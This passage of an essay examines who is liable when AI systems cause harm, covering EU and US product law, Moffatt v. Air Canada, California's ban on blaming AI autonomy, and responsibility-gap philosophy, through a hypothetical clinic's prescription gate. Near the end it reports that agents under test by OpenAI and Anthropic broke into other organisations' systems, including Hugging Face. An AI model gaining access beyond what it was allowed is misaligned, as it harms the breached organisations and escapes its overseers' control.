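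A private person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so an Austrian patient would have to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Finland continues to deny makers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted a looser version of the "excessive difficulties" condition, which may conflict with the directive.

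In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people suing for negligence, including those suing deployers. In some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI's harmful output, and could have ordered disclosure of information about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

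In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament revived the idea by calling for a new liability act, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

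But the AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do beforehand, and it gives injured people no general right to compensation. The new product directive fills part of that gap, but it does little about harm during testing, since a maker isn't liable under it for a product it has neither sold nor put into service. Van Sparrentak wants the new act to cover testing and development. Jahangir noted in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that the question is no longer hypothetical after recent incidents with AI agents.

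### Is AI a product in American law?

American courts have no statute that settles whether software is a product. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods, and courts have long refused to apply product liability to ideas and information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product.

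An AI's rating of a case as "safe" can also look like information rather than a product. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned a risk-scoring tool that New Jersey courts used to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. A mother sued after a released man allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court rejected her product liability claim, partly because nobody distributed the tool commercially and partly because it gave guidance to judges. The second reason would be weaker for the clinic's system, which acts on its own rating without waiting for a person.

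The best-known ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component.

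That distinction should help people who sue over a gate, because a missing check or a loose threshold is a design choice. But the ruling came from one trial court early in the case, and it doesn't bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. A narrower California law, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

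### Three objections

Under product liability law, a maker with a reasonable design usually owes nothing when its classifier misses a case, which can seem fair because every classifier misses some. But the patients whose cases are missed then bear the whole loss, while everyone else benefits from the faster service.

Compensation without proof of defect would avoid this. In the earlier example, the looser gate causes an average of $2,000 of harm in one renewal out of every 1,000. The maker could pay for all of it by adding $2 to the price of each renewal, plus the cost of handling claims. The maker would also have a reason to keep improving the gate after it was good enough to satisfy a court. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult, since some patients would have fallen ill anyway and a busy doctor would have made some of the same mistakes.

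Another objection is that product law does not cover many of the losses AI agents cause. US courts, like the EU directive, generally exclude pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to other property. Courts fear unlimited liability, since a single error can cost thousands of businesses money. They also reason that buyers and sellers can divide such losses by contract, but the seller often writes the contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A maker may well be to blame for such a loss, but the customer would need a claim outside product law to recover it.

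Liability may also keep useful products off the market. Several vaccine makers left the US market in the 1980s as lawsuits mounted, and in 1986 Congress created a compensation fund and protected the remaining makers from most claims. An AI that safely renews prescriptions for people who can't get an appointment could disappear for the same reason. The comparison supports limits on liability, but Congress still provided compensation for injured children by having others pay through a tax on each dose.

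A liable maker might also keep its product on the market but make it ask the doctor more often. Some of those extra questions would protect patients, but others would mainly shift responsibility to the doctor, who would be named as the decision-maker and have less time to decide.

### The reasonable computer

The law professor Ryan Abbott thinks strict liability can discourage systems that would make people safer. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he points out that the law applies a negligence standard to a human driver but product liability to a self-driving car. If the car's maker faces the heavier liability, people may keep driving themselves even when the car would crash less often.

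His proposal applies when a computer takes over a task that people used to do. If its supplier can show that the computer is safer than a reasonable person, the court should judge what the computer did by the standard of negligence. The supplier would pay if a reasonable person would not have acted that way. As computers improve, the comparison would shift to a reasonable computer. Eventually courts might judge people by that standard too, so a doctor could be negligent for making a mistake that a good system would have avoided.

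In the metformin case, the patient could ask whether a reasonable clinician would have renewed the drug for 90 days without a recent kidney test, instead of having to argue about thresholds and alternative designs. The maker might reply that busy clinicians often do this, but common practice isn't always reasonable, and a careful clinician who couldn't see the result would have asked for it. On this approach, the system's failure to escalate could be negligent even if its 1 percent estimate was the best possible from the records it had.

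Karni Chagal-Feferkorn defends a similar standard in *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), but she also considers why others have rejected it. Some think reasonableness makes sense only for people. Others doubt that judging an algorithm's conduct differs in practice from judging its programmers. Abbott would reply to the second group that a programmer can take every reasonable care and still produce a system that makes a careless-looking decision.

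Deciding which mistakes the maker should be liable for is harder. AI systems can be safer than people overall and still make errors that no competent person would make. If courts judge each decision separately, the maker of a very safe system will pay for its strange errors and get no credit for the human errors it prevents. If they judge average performance, the maker of a system that outperforms the average doctor might never be found negligent, however badly the system harms a particular patient.

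Abbott's proposal also gives up some of the protection that strict liability offers. David Vladeck, by contrast, had argued in *Machines without Principals* (2014) that when a driverless car causes a crash nobody can explain, its makers should pay without proof of fault. European lawmakers took a similar view of products generally, calling liability without fault "the sole means" of fairly apportioning the risks of modern technology in the recitals to the European Union's directive. The two approaches differ less in practice in the US, where the test for a design defect already depends on what a reasonable maker could have done differently. A patient who can't identify a better design might even do better under Abbott's rule if she can show that a careful doctor would have stopped the renewal.

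## The case for holding the deploying organisation responsible

The woman on metformin asked her clinic for a renewal and never dealt with the AI's maker. The clinic arranged for the AI to answer her, chose which drugs it may renew, and saves money whenever no doctor has to read a request. On this view, an organisation that chooses which tasks to hand over, and profits from doing so, should pay when the system injures someone.

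If one of the clinic's nurses had carelessly renewed the metformin, the patient could have sued the clinic, however well it had trained and supervised the nurse. It seems odd for the patient to lose that protection because the clinic gave the nurse's job to a machine.

### Answering for employees

Under vicarious liability, or respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit at work. The person harmed doesn't have to prove that the employer was careless, but must prove that the employee committed a wrong, usually negligence, in the course of the job. A delivery company generally isn't liable if a driver causes harm while using the van for his own purposes, which an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own".

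Employers usually aren't liable for independent contractors, because contractors decide how to do the work. A clinic that buys a renewal service from a technology company could argue that it hired a contractor. Courts look largely at control, and the clinic controls the drug list and the threshold but not how the gate reaches its estimates.

Vicarious liability is closely tied to the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. As *AI agent agency* summarises it, a principal must show that the agent is to act for them, the agent must consent, and the principal must keep a right of control. Software can't consent, and it can't be negligent in the legal sense because only a legal person can owe a duty of care. Taken literally, vicarious liability doesn't apply to the clinic, because the AI has committed no wrong for the clinic to answer for.

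### Stretching the rule to software

The legal scholar Anat Lior thinks courts should apply employer liability to AI by analogy. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, she argued that agency is a better analogy for AI than products, animals or "electronic persons". One purpose of employer liability is to make sure victims get paid when the employee has no money, and an AI never has any, as she pointed out on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024).

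Lior would also drop the exception for frolics, because she thinks nothing an AI agent does can fall outside its principal's liability. The exception seems out of place for an AI, which has no private errands. But without it, a clinic would be liable for more when it uses an AI than when it uses employees. If an attacker tricked the AI into sending patient records to a stranger, the clinic would have to pay, whereas it might escape liability if an employee stole the same records for private gain.

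Lior accepts that the principal can be hard to identify. Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Brady discusses in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The clinic clearly benefits and has some control. But the maker also earns money from each renewal and controls the gate, so the AI may have two employers. *AI Agents are not ready* describes this as layered control, in which several parties can build their own preferences into one agent.

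In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose holding the people and organisations behind an AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care. This avoids the question of whether an AI can commit a wrong. Current AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so laws that require an intention could leave the agents' users immune. The objective standards would also cover the choice to use AI in the first place. The question for the clinic would be whether it was reasonable to let software that can't see hospital results renew a drug cleared by the kidneys.

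Whether the clinic itself was careless is a much easier question for a court than whether software is an employee. It also puts the burden of proof back on the patient.

A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes that whoever deploys an AI be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. Where the law requires intent, courts would ask whether the AI had it. Google would be liable for a Chinese model it ran on its own hardware. The rule is less clear when a clinic uses the maker's system over the internet, since both the clinic and the maker could be said to deploy it. Courts would also have to decide what an AI intended, the problem Ayres and Balkin wanted to avoid.

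Others doubt that agency law can do this much. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses it to describe the problems that can arise because an agent may know things its principal doesn't, has discretion in how it acts, and may not be loyal. But Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at enormous speed and scale. A reviewer on Jotwell asks whether it makes sense to speak of an AI's loyalty at all, or only of bad programming.

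Kolt's point is a serious problem for the clinic trying to manage its AI, but less of one for the patient. An AI won't take more care for fear of dismissal, as a nurse might, but the prospect of paying damages can still influence the managers who decide what the AI may do.

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts can attribute an AI's conduct to people or institutions without giving the AI any legal status. They leave open which people or institutions, and the law firm Jones Walker lists developers, deployers, integrators and users as candidates. A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), offers a practical reason to start with the deployer. She argues that corporations and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. Even if an AI agent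 has no such person behind it, a clinic that deploys one has an address and a medical director who can be questioned.

### How liability would change the clinic's choices

The clinic's AI grants 900 renewals a month by itself, three of them dangerous. Suppose again that a doctor's review costs $10 and that the average dangerous renewal does $2,000 of harm. The AI then saves the clinic $9,000 a month and does $6,000 of harm to patients. A clinic that had to pay for the harm would still save $3,000 a month, but it would want to know which drugs were causing the harm.

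Suppose 100 of the 900 renewals are for drugs cleared by the kidneys, including two of the three dangerous renewals. Sending all 100 to a doctor costs $1,000. If the doctor catches 60 percent of the dangerous renewals, this prevents an average of $2,400 of harm a month. Taking those drugs off the AI's list therefore saves a clinic $1,400 if it pays for all the harm, including whatever the doctor misses, but costs it $1,000 if it pays for none.

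The maker could impose the same restriction on every clinic, but this would waste doctors' time at any clinic whose system can read hospital results. Each clinic is better placed to know what its own AI can see. This is the best argument for holding the deployer liable, and it applies even if the maker is more to blame for the gate.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within days. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel,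 as explained on a page linked in the chatbot's answer.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

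Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost.

Rivers held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the company itself had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. People often cite the case as though the airline was instead liable for its chatbot in the way an employer is liable for an employee. Rivers needed little evidence to find that the company had been negligent. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and it couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of the site over another.

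The ruling is weak authority. Steve Hedley, a legal academic, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis when he shared it on a mailing list (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The ruling would help the metformin patient answer a clinic that blamed its software. But the clinic could still point to the system's approval and the recommended setting, while Air Canada had no comparable defence.

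### California's ban on blaming the AI

California later wrote the tribunal's main point into law. Since January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through Assembly Bill 316, has barred makers and users of AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this defence. Its only example of a defendant trying it was Moffatt's case. It quoted a news report that said Air Canada had called the chatbot a separate legal entity, but that was Rivers's description of what the airline's argument implied.

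The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet worried that courts might read the bill as banning any evidence about how an AI behaved. The final text lets defendants use every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

| What the clinic might argue in California | Does the statute allow it? |
|---|---|
| "The AI approved the renewal by itself, so we aren't liable." | No |
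| "The patient would have fallen ill anyway." | Yes |
| "Nobody could have foreseen this." | Yes |
| "The hospital was slow to pass on the result." | Yes |
| "The maker designed the gate badly." | Yes |

The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted, which seems right. It stops a clinic and a maker from both blaming the AI, but they can still blame each other, and the patient still has to prove a case against at least one of them.

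### Duties before anyone is hurt

The EU's AI Act gives makers and deployers separate duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and stop it, and they must stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much.

Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and tell the maker if the system appears dangerous. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

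Neither article requires a person to approve every decision, so a clinic may let an AI act alone in some cases. But this clinic's doctor never sees the cases the gate misses and has no authority to change the drug list or the threshold. If Article 26 applied, a court or regulator could treat both problems as the clinic's failures, though newspapers might have blamed the doctor.

It doesn't apply to such a clinic yet. An AI that decides on treatment would probably be high-risk because it is a medical device. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in regulated products of this kind, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. Until then, a European patient could still cite the two articles as a description of what careful companies do.

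Singapore has taken a softer approach to AI agents. In January 2026 it launched a governance framework that stresses that "humans are ultimately accountable", according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The guidance covers agents they buy as well as those they build.

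Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists "making humans meaningfully accountable" and "enabling end-user responsibility" as two of the framework's four main aims. Without the word "meaningfully", a company could comply by putting a doctor's name on a label. Because the framework is voluntary, ordinary law and contracts still determine how much of a loss the company, its supplier and the end user each bear in Singapore.

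### How contracts move the loss

Whoever pays the patient may not bear the final loss, because the contract between the clinic and the maker can shift it. The contract might include a disclaimer that the maker doesn't promise accurate results. A liability cap limits what the maker can owe the clinic, often to the fees the clinic paid over the previous year. Either side may also indemnify the other, which means promising to cover its losses when an outsider sues.

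Suppose the clinic pays the maker $24,000 a year, and a court orders the clinic to pay a patient $400,000. The clinic then proves that the gate was at fault. If the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the clinic recovers $24,000 and loses the other $376,000. The patient might instead sue the maker and win. But if the clinic has agreed to indemnify the maker for such claims, the maker can recover the money from the clinic, which ends up paying for the maker's mistake.

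These terms don't limit what the patient can claim, because she never agreed to them. The clinic might ask her to sign a separate waiver, but courts can be hostile to medical waivers. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital made a patient sign on admission. The EU's new product liability directive likewise stops makers from contracting out of their liability to injured people.

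Consumers who use an AI agent directly are more exposed because they accept the provider's terms. JPMorgan's customers, for example, bear the losses its agent causes. *AI agent agency* warns that comparing these products with legal agents can lead consumers to think the software owes them loyalty. In the same transaction, the provider's terms may cap or waive its liability.

### Can a small clinic answer for a gate it can't inspect?

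A clinic with four doctors can't examine the gate's code, retrain its model or negotiate much with a large technology company. Making it pay for the gate's errors can look like Elish's moral crumple zone, with a small business in the operator's place.

This is a good objection to blaming the clinic for errors it couldn't detect. Suppose the maker releases an update that makes the gate worse at recognising drug interactions, and doesn't tell the clinic. The maker could have found the problem by testing the update, but the clinic's spot checks might not reveal it for months, so the clinic isn't to blame for the first few injuries.

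In the metformin case, by contrast, the medical director could have learned that the gate couldn't read hospital results without inspecting its code. Like the doctor, the director could have asked, or had someone test the system with an invented patient. Employers can't observe a nurse's reasoning directly either, but we still expect them to check what the nurse is qualified to do.

Even when the clinic is blameless, there is a case for letting the patient collect from it, since she knows who her clinic is and may never find out whose model it uses. The clinic could buy insurance. Its expected bill is $6,000 a month, but that average includes a small chance of a claim for millions, which would close it down. An insurer covering a thousand such clinics could compare their gates and charge less to clinics with safer ones. The insurer would then do some of the inspecting that a small clinic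 can't afford.

However, insurance would give the maker little reason to improve if a cap limits what the clinic and its insurer can recover to a year's fees. Deployer liability works much better when the clinic can make the maker pay for the part of the loss that the maker caused. Legislators could ensure this by making caps unenforceable for such claims, though makers would then raise their prices.

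### When the maker is also the deployer

An AI company that runs its own agents is both maker and deployer. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' systems, and neither company had a customer to blame.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Bloomberg's sources said it was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

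The dispute is over whether the AI Act covers testing. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company can be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, but a fine doesn't compensate the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

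OpenAI also faces two lawsuits in California over its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November, calling the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

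A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint relies on a new California statute and calls OpenAI both the developer and the deployer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

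The statute prevents OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defence. But the nonprofit accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law, which applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access. Ruling out that defence doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI had the required knowledge. Ayres and Balkin warned about this problem, and a negligence claim would avoid it.

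The nonprofit also has to show that it was itself injured, and points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. Hugging Face would have had a more direct claim. The nonprofit's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called it "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said he had gone ahead because Hugging Face wasn't taking action.

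## The case that no one is fully responsible

The lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion may fail if nobody at OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. Similarly, if people deserve moral blame only for what they could foresee and control, an AI system might cause serious harm for which nobody deserves much blame, or any. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Machines their makers can't predict

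Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary machines, which come with instructions about what they will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down his house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect it.

Machines that learn while they work don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift's makers couldn't have predicted this, because it had changed its own settings since installation. It also learns by trial and error, so its makers must accept some errors. Because nobody can read what a neural network has learned, its makers can only find out how it behaves by testing it.

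Another of Matthias's examples, a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist, is closer to a safety gate. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which frighten healthy people and cost them money. He thinks the programmer isn't to blame for the false alarms, since some errors were inevitable and these are the less dangerous kind. No senior pathologist could have checked the results either, because the machine is used only where there are none.

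The metformin clinic can't use either excuse. Its gate lets some dangerous requests through to save doctors' time, and a doctor was on call all evening. The gate also might not learn while in use. If it changes only through updates, its maker can test the exact version the clinic will use, which the lift's engineers could not do.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks whom we could try for the war crime.

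The programmers have a defence if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. They also have one if the weapon learned to make choices they couldn't predict, much as parents aren't responsible for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire knowing some shells will go astray. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. Punishing the weapon would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be held responsible for them.

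He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. Medicine has no such rule. Patients sometimes die even when everyone has treated them properly, and we don't conclude that the treatment was wrong.

Sparrow also thought that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like artillery. A prescription gate is like artillery too because it has no aims of its own, so his argument would leave the clinic responsible for its misses. The agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment are perhaps closer to his imagined aircraft.

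### The argument applied to a miss

Applied to the metformin renewal, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. This harm happened because the gate decided that no person needed to see the request.
3. Nobody could foresee that decision. The maker and the clinic's managers knew nothing about the patient, and the doctor knew nothing about the request.
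4. The AI system can't deserve blame, because it can't understand what it did wrong or suffer for it.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the harm.
6. If a nurse had made the same mistake, the nurse would have deserved blame.

The argument needs the last step because nobody deserves blame for a flood either, and a flood doesn't leave a responsibility gap. This step follows a condition proposed by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which the survey article *Responsibility Gaps* describes.

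Adding a doctor to the system closes the responsibility gap only for the requests the system escalates, not for those it should have escalated but didn't. Sparrow noticed a milder version of this problem with fighter pilots, who may have the final say on whether to shoot but still rely on a computer to label each aircraft as friend or foe. The doctor is more dependent than the pilot, because the doctor relies on the gate even to learn that there is a decision to make.

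However, the comparison with the nurse weakens the argument in this case. If a careful nurse with the same records would also have renewed the metformin, the nurse would not have deserved blame, and there is no gap in responsibility. If a careful nurse would have asked for a recent kidney test first, the clinic could have foreseen that a system that never asks for one would hurt somebody.

### Does a known error rate make a miss foreseeable?

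The clinic has three misses a month, and one in 20 puts a patient in hospital, so the chance of at least one hospital stay in a year is about 84 percent. A medical director with these figures can foresee that a patient will probably be injured, but not which one.

Matthias thinks such figures don't settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But not knowing whom a brick will hit doesn't excuse a builder who drops one into a busy street every month.

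A doctor who vaccinates thousands of children knows that one may have a severe reaction, but deserves no blame when it happens, because leaving them unvaccinated would be worse. Blame therefore depends on whether the risk was justified. People who accept a known error rate are answerable for that decision, even if nobody could have predicted the particular error.

The error rate is more informative when broken down by type of drug. The clinic's gate was wrong in one in 300 approvals overall, but in 2 of the 100 for drugs cleared by the kidneys and one in 800 for all other drugs. The 2 percent rate for drugs cleared by the kidneys was twice what the gate estimated for the metformin request. A director who had seen these figures and left metformin on the list could hardly call the patient's injury unforeseeable.

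### The wish to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher worries less about compensation, which strict liability or an insurance fund can provide, than about punishment. When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit, and psychological experiments suggest that they want the punishment to fit what the culprit deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. Danaher argues that as robots cause more harm, people will increasingly look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it.

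Danaher holds that a person deserves punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness isn't enough. A court could therefore order the clinic to pay for its negligence, and the patient's family could still have nobody to punish. Large teams build these systems, so each member bears only a small share of any remaining blame.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) tested people's reactions to Sparrow's bombing scenario in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon responsible, and they partly excused the humans who used it. This suggests that people still want to assign blame when a machine acts, and that they can blame something that can't deserve it.

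Danaher doesn't think we should satisfy this wish regardless of the consequences. He fears that people will pick a scapegoat, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, or lose faith in the courts. One solution would be to make a company's senior managers answer for its robots as commanders answer for their troops, which would at least give the managers fair warning. But he cites the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines even though communications had broken down and he allegedly knew nothing about them.

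In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If a hospital has one ventilator and two dying patients, letting a machine choose might spare a doctor a terrible burden. This argument doesn't apply to the metformin clinic, where a blood test would have revealed the right decision.

### Why critics see no gap

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the worry is confused. Danaher summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, nobody is a suitable target for blame, and it was a mistake to demand one.

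Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer also deny that AI creates responsibility gaps, in *Technologically blurred accountability?* (2017). They define a gap as a case where it seems fitting to hold someone to account for a harm to some degree, but no one can fittingly be held to account to that degree. It is hard to find a case that clearly meets both conditions. In the metformin case, it seems fitting to hold someone to account because nobody checked which records the system could read, but then we can hold the people who should have checked to account. If everyone had made every reasonable check, we would have much less reason to think that someone should be held to account.

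Others doubt that AI is special. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, point out that people also have limited insight into their actions and limited control over them. A radiologist may be unable to explain why a scan looked suspicious, yet we hold radiologists responsible for their readings. Vallor and Vierkant think the more important difference is that people are vulnerable to one another in a way that machines are not.

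The critics seem right about the metformin case, because the medical director could have discovered the problem with a single question. Their position is harder to defend when the error is stranger. Suppose the gate could read every hospital result and the maker had tested it thoroughly, but it still misread a kidney value that any nurse would have understood. A nurse who misread that value would deserve some blame. Here the maker and the clinic took reasonable care, so Tigard would say that nobody deserves any.

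I think it's right to say that no one is fully to blame, because it would be unfair to invent a culprit. But the patient has still lost something, since a nurse could have explained the mistake and been sorry for it.

Tigard partly agrees, because he thinks giving reasons can meet some of the demand for accountability. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), he adds that blame and similar responses make sense only if their target can understand and respond to them. For now, the patient would get a much better response from a person at the clinic than from its software.

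### Tracing the harm to a person

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turn the problem into two requirements for designers. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

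The obvious candidates are the people who set the threshold, along with the doctor on the label.

| Person | Could they understand the system and its effects? | Would they see themselves as responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's engineer, who suggested 2 percent | Partly: the engineer knows the gate but not how slowly the local hospital reports results | Perhaps not, because the clinic made the final choice |
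| The medical director, who kept 2 percent | Yes, by asking the maker what the system can't see | Perhaps not, because the maker recommended the figure |
| The doctor on the label | Partly: the doctor could ask about records but may never see the error rates | Only for escalated requests |

The medical director comes closest to meeting the condition for full responsibility, but the engineer and the director could each sincerely believe that the threshold was the other's responsibility. If the director should have known better, the condition is met and the harm traces back to them. If nobody was in a position to understand both things, the clinic should not have switched the system on, and whoever did so without checking can be blamed for that.

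The clinic could ask the director to sign for the threshold, as *Recursive Governance* asks executives to sign for an agent's risks. The signature would mean little unless the director had seen the error rates and could change the setting. Even then, the system would fail the tracking condition, because it couldn't respond to a steep fall in kidney function, which is a decisive reason not to renew metformin.

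### From blame to control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also deny that there are responsibility gaps. In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), they argue that some harms are blameless, and that for the rest we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the real danger as a "control gap", where a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk morally acceptable.

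The clinic's AI has a control gap even in months when nobody falls ill. The clinic can close it in advance with a fixed rule on kidney tests. This is an advantage over theories of blame, which usually apply only after an injury. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a patient injured by an acceptably safe system is not helped by learning that its control was adequate.

Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) separates two problems, the difficulty of finding out who is to blame and cases where the wrong people have control. Our on-call doctor has the second problem, because the doctor's name is on every prescription but the clinic controls the drug list.

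### Taking responsibility voluntarily

When no one would otherwise be responsible for a harm, someone might be able to accept responsibility voluntarily. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

Maximilian Kiener objects to this in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022). He doesn't think a commander can come to deserve blame and punishment just by agreeing to accept them. In his view, people can instead take on answerability, a duty to explain the harm and respond to those who suffered it, even after the harm has happened.

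The medical director could visit the patient, explain why no doctor saw her request, apologise, and tell her what the clinic has changed. The visit would be worth a good deal even if the director had done nothing wrong, but much less if the clinic had hired someone to apologise who had no power to change the system. Someone would also have to volunteer, and a clinic's lawyers may advise against it while a lawsuit is possible.

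### Making the AI a legal person

Lawmakers have considered making the AI itself liable. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several options for robot liability. One was to eventually give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The idea had some precedent, since companies are already legal persons that can own property and be sued.

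More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics opposed legal personhood for robots in a 2018 open letter to the European Commission. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do, and that makers might use it to escape liability. The Commission didn't adopt it, and its expert group on liability rejected it in 2019, reasoning that existing people and companies can answer for the harm. An electronic person would also need its own money to pay claims, and its owners would then risk only that money.

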